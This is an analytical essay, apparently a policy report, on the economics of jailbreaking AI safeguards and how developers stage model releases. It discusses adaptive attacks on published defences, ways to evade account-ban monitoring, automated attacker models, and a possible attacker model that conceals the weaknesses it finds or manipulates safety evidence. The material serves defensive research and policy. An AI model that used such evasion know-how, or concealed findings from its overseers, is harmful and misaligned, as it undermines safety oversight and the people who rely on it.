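An outsider has more time. 智东西 reports that Anthropic expects attackers to spend weeks or months looking for weaknesses after a release. An outsider can also bypass the strongest safeguards. The Next Web reports that contractors had unblocked access to Claude and that many of the vendors who hired them did not screen them adequately. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got such a job before April 2026, and that person would not have needed a jailbreak.

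An attacker may find it easier still to switch to another company's model, since jailbreak prices differ more than a hundredfold between developers. If several models can give the same dangerous help, the attacker pays only the lowest price, however much the other companies spend on safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a minimum standard based on defences some developers already have.

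### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that attackers have the advantage. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

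The difference came mainly from adaptation. The defences' inventors had usually tested them with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence and revised it based on the results. They used calculations on the model's parameters, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model suggested changes, and a competition with more than 500 people. Attacks on Meta's SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time with the search. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

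One result suggests that a developer gains only a little by keeping a defence's design secret. A defence called MELON relies on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the test and 95% of the time with it.

These results don't show that every safeguard will fail, since the 12 defences were mostly research proposals and none was a full production system with classifiers, monitoring and account bans. *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI, notes that researchers had done little to test such layered systems. Nasr and colleagues also think that models can gain real robustness if new attacks are generated during training, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

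They examine whether a defence can be broken, and deliberately leave aside how hard it is to break. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence offers no fundamental security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for judging a new idea. A company trying to stop criminals also has to consider the difficulty, because a defence that anyone could break with enough effort may still stop most people who try.

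### Expert time per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rough measure of how much work a jailbreak takes. The institute's experts attacked the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the time required rose from ten minutes for the earlier system to seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

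Two systems are not enough to establish a trend. The first jailbreak took ten minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness, while the other system required finding a new one. Much of the increase could therefore have come from repairing known weaknesses, which a developer can do only once. Biology is also one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The institute usually found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects, and basic, widely available ones still worked on some very recent systems.

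### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker now needs *C* requests to break a safeguard. Each new generation of safeguards multiplies that number by *d*, and each new generation of attacker divides it by *a*. After *n* generations on both sides, the cost is

*C*(*d*/*a*)^*n*

If *d* is larger than *a*, attacks take more requests with each generation. If *a* is larger, they take fewer, even though every safeguard is better than the last. For example, Anvil's 2,631 requests for the earlier safeguards of Opus 5.5 can serve as *C*, and the rise to 9,003 gives a *d* of 3.4. If each new attacker halved the number of requests (*a* = 2), an attack would take about 12,900 requests after three generations. If each new attacker cut the number to a fifth (*a* = 5), it would take about 830.

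An outsider whose attacker model is *g* generations behind the best one pays *a*^*g* times as much. This lag makes attacks more expensive but doesn't change whether their cost rises or falls over time. The two sides may also improve at different rates. A developer can retrain a classifier several times between one attacker generation and the next, and each useful revision multiplies the attacker's cost again.

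Researchers have measured *d* in several ways, each time keeping the attacker fixed. Where a study gives success rates, dividing the old rate by the new one approximates *d*, because an attack that works half as often takes about twice as many attempts.

| Attacker | Change in safeguards | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fixed collection of attacks | Earlier to later classifier for hidden reasoning | 79 |
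| Anvil | Earlier to later safeguards on Opus 5.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 18 |
| Gray Swan's human-written injections | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Experts at the UK AI Security Institute | Two systems released six months apart | 40 |

These values range from 1 to 79, so *d* depends on the attack as well as the safeguard. It is largest for attacks that a developer has had a chance to learn from and smallest for unfamiliar ones. Anvil's 3.4 is probably the most useful value for predicting what a persistent attacker will do, because Anvil adapts. But it comes from two versions of one classifier, not two full generations of models.

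There is no comparable figure for *a*. Anthropic found that Anvil succeeded more often when it used a more capable Claude model, but 智东西 doesn't give the number of requests for each model. The capability-gap curve shows how success changes with ability, but its targets had no separate classifiers.

Franco's study comes closest to measuring both factors, because the attacker and the target both changed. Adaptive search succeeded on 8.8% of requests when the newer Qwen attacked Fable 5.1, up from 5.0% when the older Qwen attacked Fable 5. That implies a *d*/*a* of about 0.57, so the attacker gained more. But one comparison can't separate the two factors, because the same ratio would result if *d* were 2 and *a* were 3.5, or if the safeguards had become worse and the attacker had hardly improved.

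To separate the effect of better attackers from that of better safeguards, researchers would need to test several generations of attacker against several generations of safeguard, in every combination. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, because companies replace their old classifiers and don't let the public test them. A developer has everything it needs to run these tests. With three versions of each, Anthropic would need nine Anvil runs of about a day each. It would then have to decide whether to publish a figure showing how quickly its safeguards become less effective.

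### How monitoring changes the cost

The model counts requests but leaves out the risk that each one gets an outsider's account banned. If every request has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a ban, an account survives *N* requests with probability 0.999^*N*. That is about 7% for 2,631 requests and 0.01% for 9,003. At that rate, the later safeguards, which made the attack 3.4 times as long, also made a single account almost 600 times less likely to last to the end.

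The advantage depends on whether an attacker can continue the same attack from a new account:

| | 2,631 requests | 9,003 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one account is enough | 7% | 0.01% |
| Accounts needed for about a 95% chance of finishing, if progress carries over | 6 | 15 |
| Accounts needed on average, if each ban means starting again | 14 | 8,200 |

Most progress probably carries over from a banned account to the next, because the attacker stores the attacking model's notes on its own hardware. In that case, needing 15 accounts is a modest obstacle for a criminal group that buys stolen ones. Bans are much more effective when a company can link the new accounts to the old one, for example through payment details, and close them all at once.

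Preparing an attack elsewhere would avoid most of the risk. If someone developed a jailbreak on an open-weight model, as in the cases that CyberScoop describes, and needed only ten requests to adapt it, their account would have a 99% chance of surviving. An attack on a private classifier is harder to prepare, because outsiders have no copy to practise on.

Real bans are not independent events. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic uses Claude's ratings of its own conversations. Each night, software groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. Waiting for several flags makes sense because, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a user with a hundred harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

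As a result, the risk for each request starts low and rises quickly as flags accumulate. This is bad for an attacker who works slowly from one account. But Anvil needed at most three and a half hours for its first success on each hacking task, so an equally fast outsider could finish before the nightly check. The company could close the account and repair the weakness only after that first success.

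Anthropic could instead block conversations immediately, but the ratings work poorly for that. In a test, real-time blocking cut attack success only from 79% to 54%, because each block gives the attacker information about what to change. Delayed monitoring doesn't provide that information, which is an advantage against an attacker who adapts.

The true chance of a ban may also be far from 0.1%. 凤凰网 reports that the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. If most of these violations happened before the company acted, the risk per request for that customer must have been much lower. But a business may pass on requests from many users, so an individual account could face a higher risk.

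### What happens when both sides invest more

The cost model assumes that *d* and *a* stay constant. Before language models could do any of this work, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied a related question in international security. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides spend more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, more spending helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

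A small calculation shows how this can happen with software flaws. Suppose a system has *m* flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance of having at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^*m*

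With 20 flaws, the results are:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of a usable flaw | 18% | 85% | 99.7% | 85% | 18% | 2% |

When both sides search badly, the attacker often finds nothing, but when both search moderately well, it almost always finds something the defender missed. The defender wins only when both search almost completely, because it has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. Automated red teaming could therefore help attackers for some years but favour defenders in the end.

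Anvil's results give a rough idea of where developers are on this scale. In the biology tests, human testers used strategies from 48 groups and Anvil from 36, with 30 groups in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives 48 × 36 ÷ 30, or about 58 groups in total. Anvil would then have found 62% of them, people 83%, and the two together 94%. If Anthropic could repair everything that either had found, an outsider as thorough as its human testers would still find about three more groups.

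This estimate is probably too favourable to the defender. Anvil and the human testers probably both tried the obvious ideas first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. Each group also contains many different attacks, and blocking some doesn't block the rest.

The more serious doubt is whether safeguards resemble software. A programmer can remove a flaw completely, but a classifier that has learned to block one wording may still miss another, and making it stricter means refusing more legitimate requests. Anvil could still get past the improved classifiers for hidden reasoning, though more slowly. Each new model may also have new weaknesses, so the search has to start again. If the number of weaknesses is practically unlimited, defence may never gain the advantage, however much both sides invest.

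### The case for optimism

Defence has improved most on the subjects where failure would be worst. An expert now needs hours instead of minutes to break the best biology safeguards, and red teamers working with Cunningham and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of their finished system in 1,700 hours. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, has worked on AI robustness for a decade. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently but has become less so.

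Defenders also gain from more capable models. Anthropic tested Claude models of four sizes on rating their own conversations. With false alarms held at 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The ratings added less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model. A monitor that uses the newest model improves with every release, unlike an older safeguard facing a better attacker.

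But much of this evidence comes from human attackers, and according to 智东西, Anvil got past similar safeguards within a day or two. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that people still did better than automated search, with success rates of 100% and 69% on a selection of their tests. Thirteen months later, Anvil had beaten people in most of Anthropic's comparisons. The targets and the access were different, so these results don't give a value for *a*, but they suggest that automated attackers are improving quickly. The evidence supports optimism about defending a few well-defended subjects against today's outsiders, but it doesn't show that safeguards will stay ahead of attackers that improve with every generation.

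### The case for pessimism

Much of attackers' improvement comes from other people's work. A company has to build and test each new safeguard, while an outsider can simply replace an old attacker model with a newer one. The best open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

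A successful jailbreak is also more useful to an attacker with each generation of models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Even if jailbreaks take more effort, more people may attempt them when the result is a model that is much better at hacking.

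The best reply is that a safeguard doesn't have to hold forever. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it cheaply. During that time, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, criminals no longer need to jailbreak the closed model, so its safeguards can prevent little further harm.

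By this standard, a safeguard on hacking has to keep most attackers out for four to seven months, which is much easier than staying ahead for many generations. But the delay is useful only if defenders can act that quickly. They can often repair a software flaw within months, whereas preparing for a new biological weapon may take years.

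## Which model to release first, and to whom

In 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare by controlling who got its Mythos and Fable models and when. Three days after the first public release, a US government order led the company to withdraw both.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners (including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software before such abilities spread.

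Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but it first needed safeguards against hacking. It planned to try them on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm. Claude Opus 4.7, released about a week later, was the first model with these safeguards. Anthropic had also experimented with weakening that model's hacking skills during training, and invited security professionals to apply for access suited to their work.

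On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), still said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had changed its position since April.

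Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic stopped waiting for its safeguards to be precise. On 2 June it described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched with Fable 5 were strong, but Anthropic deliberately let them block many harmless requests.

The tests before release were mostly reassuring. Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards against hacking without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak methods. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. The company went ahead because it doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make jailbreaking slow and difficult enough that it can catch universal jailbreaks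 before people use them on a large scale.

### The withdrawal and return

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

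Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and largely agreed. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, reports her view that the researchers had made ordinary requests for help repairing code and that the model was "working as intended".

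This is mostly one side's account. The order gave no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic had a strong interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Anthropic also chose to consult Moussouris, though it did not pay her. The dispute may not have been entirely technical. Willison cites an Axios report in which a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute.

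Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier did little for security. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The classifier wrongly blocked more requests from programmers, while an attacker could presumably get the same help from the older model or a competitor's.

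### A scale for jailbreak severity

During the dispute, neither side had an agreed way to express how serious the jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things:

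- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

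Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak also gave attackers no new capability, which would presumably make it CJS-0. The draft therefore supports the company's own side of the dispute, which is a good reason to have an independent body maintain the scale. But the comparison with existing tools is sensible, because without it a government could withdraw a model for giving help that people can easily get elsewhere.

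Adding the scores is harder to defend, because a secret technique that only experts could use might get a low total even if it let them do something devastating. The assessor can correct this by raising the level, but then the result depends on the assessor's judgement, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent.

Automated attackers also make the scores less stable. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability. If outsiders had a system as good as Anvil, they might find the same jailbreak in a day, and its discoverability score should rise even if the jailbreak and the target stayed the same. But its capability gain would fall as other models caught up with the target. A company with unrepaired jailbreaks would have to score them again after any major release, including a competitor's.

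### One model in two versions

Anthropic has continued to release one underlying model in two versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair. Fable 5.2 has safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5.2 is for security organisations and life scientists that the company has vetted. For most work the safeguards make little difference. On scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

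Anthropic has offered security teams three levels of access to its models since October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on computer systems. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

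Releasing two versions lets the public use a new model's other abilities without waiting for perfect safeguards against hacking. It also makes those safeguards more important, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards of Fable 5.2 has, in effect, Mythos 5.2. In April, jailbreaking Opus 4.7 did not give an outsider the abilities of Mythos Preview, which was a separate model with restricted access.

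### Keeping the attacker model private

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-Red, the attacker model it trained to find prompt injections, and keeps it for internal use. It deliberately trained malicious skills into this model and, according to *GPT-Red*, keeps it separate so that hostile users can't get those skills. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo says that training such an attacker is not something "someone could easily do". That is plausible for an attacker this strong, but Transluce's small trained models show that a much cheaper one can still be effective.

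Withholding Mythos from everyone would have hurt defenders more than withholding GPT-Red does. Thousands of organisations have software to repair, and Mythos helps them find the flaws. GPT-Red is useful mainly to people who build AI models and agents. But many companies build agents on OpenAI's models, and they can't use GPT-Red to test those agents. The weaknesses in Vendy, the vending-machine agent, were discovered because OpenAI chose to attack it. OpenAI could help such companies without giving them the model by running GPT-Red on their agents and reporting the weaknesses. It would need to confirm that each company owned the agent it submitted.

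Anthropic can't withhold its attacker in the same way, because Anvil runs on Claude, which the company sells to the public. Anthropic has to rely instead on Claude's safeguards against helping with attacks.

### Options for ordering releases

Before every release, a developer could require a test in which an unguarded copy of the new model attacks the model's safeguards, since the new model will often be the strongest attacker available. The test takes computing power and perhaps a few days, and the developer has to isolate an unguarded copy of its most capable model. A more basic problem is whether to trust the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists among its main risks that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence about whether their successors are safe. An attacker model with hidden aims could find a weakness and not report it. To check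 for this, a developer could plant known weaknesses and count how many the model reports, and could also use older models and people as attackers.

**Developers could guard current models against helping to attack others.** Anvil's results suggest that this can work, but honest researchers would then need an exemption. Anthropic's October programme admits only organisations to its Red Team tier, which excludes people who work alone. The programme is for work on software and networks, and it isn't clear that it would cover using Claude to attack another AI model. The main objection to guarding models this way is that malicious users can switch to an open-weight attacker, while researchers studying how dangerous Claude is as an attacker need Claude itself.

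**A developer can try its safeguards on a weaker model first.** This lets it learn from real use while a failure would still do limited harm. But the safeguards will wrongly block some users of the weaker model while preventing little harm, and the stronger model will come out later. The trial may also give false confidence, because skilled attackers have less reason to break into a weaker model. Those who do try can practise against safeguards that the developer plans to reuse on the stronger one.

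A weaker model may also not stay weak enough to test new safeguards on safely. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%, higher than the 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users. If Anthropic tried new safeguards on its latest Opus and they failed, it could release about as much hacking ability as Mythos 5.1 had.

Project Glasswing is the best evidence for staging access so that defenders get a new model first. Claims Journal reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But an organisation becomes more secure only when it repairs a flaw, and Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and repairing flaws the main bottleneck. Organisations outside the programme have to wait, even if attackers are just as interested in them. Restricted access can also fail. A VKTR headline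 refers to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. If attackers get in that early, the vetted defenders have almost no head start, and everyone else is worse off than under a general release with safeguards.

**A stronger attacker is a reason to retest older models.** Older models may have faced only weaker attackers in testing, and some lack newer safeguards. Opus 4.6, for example, had no classifiers that block hacking requests. But retesting takes computing time for every model still in service, and repairs can disrupt products that customers have built on those models. Retesting may also protect very little if a free model can already do whatever the older model can. Jailbreaking the older model would then give an attacker no added capability, and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the draft scale. A developer could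 therefore limit retesting to models that are still more capable than the best free alternatives, and to any model that answers requests blocked elsewhere.

**Developers should give outside evaluators the same attacker model they use themselves,** so that evaluators can check their claims under the same conditions. OpenAI has already given the UK AI Security Institute nearly this much access, sharing unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. Sharing an attacker model creates more opportunities for theft, though a developer could let evaluators use it on the developer's own computers. Evaluators would also need attackers of their own, because any shared model will miss some weaknesses. The Next Web reports that GPT-Red is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, so evaluators who used only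 GPT-Red would probably miss the same weaknesses as OpenAI.

### What policies and laws require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary. The July 2026 version separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The table assesses the six options against that policy, the company's other promises and the two laws discussed below.

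| Option | Status |
|---|---|
| Attack a new model with itself | Proposal. EU law requires adversarial testing but not a particular attacker |
| Guard current models and exempt vetted users | Partly policy. Anthropic promises classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users, but makes no specific promise about attacks on other models |
| Try safeguards on a weaker model first | Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, but its policy doesn't require it |
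| Stage access | Anthropic's current practice for hacking and biology, and a promise of early access for the US government |
| Retest older models with each stronger attacker | Proposal. Anthropic promises regular reports on all its public models, but not new attacks on them |
| Give outside evaluators the same attacker | Proposal |

The closest thing to a rule about retesting is the requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to cover each public model and discuss how well its safeguards work, but Anthropic could rely on old test results. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it also has to analyse that model's risks, but not the risk that the new model could help people attack older ones.

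The policy also does not guarantee that Anthropic will keep using Anvil. The company calls the goals on its roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments", and it removed the internal red-teaming goal after meeting it. If a Risk Report describes Anvil as one of the company's precautions, Anthropic has to keep using it or disclose the change.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models and safeguards when a release significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Government testers could then attack the safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic said it would provide staff and computing power for this work and tell the government about significant jailbreaks. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal is to cover the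 evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to use its newest model as the attacker or to release its models in a particular order. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company's promise can become a legal duty. But Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't automatically binding under that law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

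The US government's strongest intervention used export controls rather than an AI safety law. In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This resembles licensing, but the government had not published a standard that developers could design their safeguards to meet. Without one, a developer can follow a careful release plan and still have to withdraw its model over a jailbreak it considers trivial.

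### What one developer's order of release can achieve

Anthropic's policy explains why the company no longer promises to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of what other developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to study the newest models. GovAI notes that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The argument for dropping that commitment is reasonable, but any company can use it to justify continuing, and if they all do, none will pause to improve its safeguards.

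Restricting Mythos is useful only for a short time, because it protects very little once other companies or the developers of open-weight models catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

A flaw that a Glasswing partner has repaired stays repaired even after a competitor releases an unguarded model. Safeguards don't have this lasting effect, because a better classifier on Claude doesn't stop someone who uses another model. Staged access is therefore most useful when defenders can use the new model to make permanent repairs, as they can in software but not in biology.

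A developer can choose the order in which it releases its own models, but attackers can also use models from other companies. If the developer tests a successor's safeguards only with its own models, it may miss attacks that outsiders can already make with others. It should also test with the best models from other companies, and repeat the test when one of them releases a stronger model.

Anthropic does promise to delay development and release in one situation, which is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking skills, and those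 skills were Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview.
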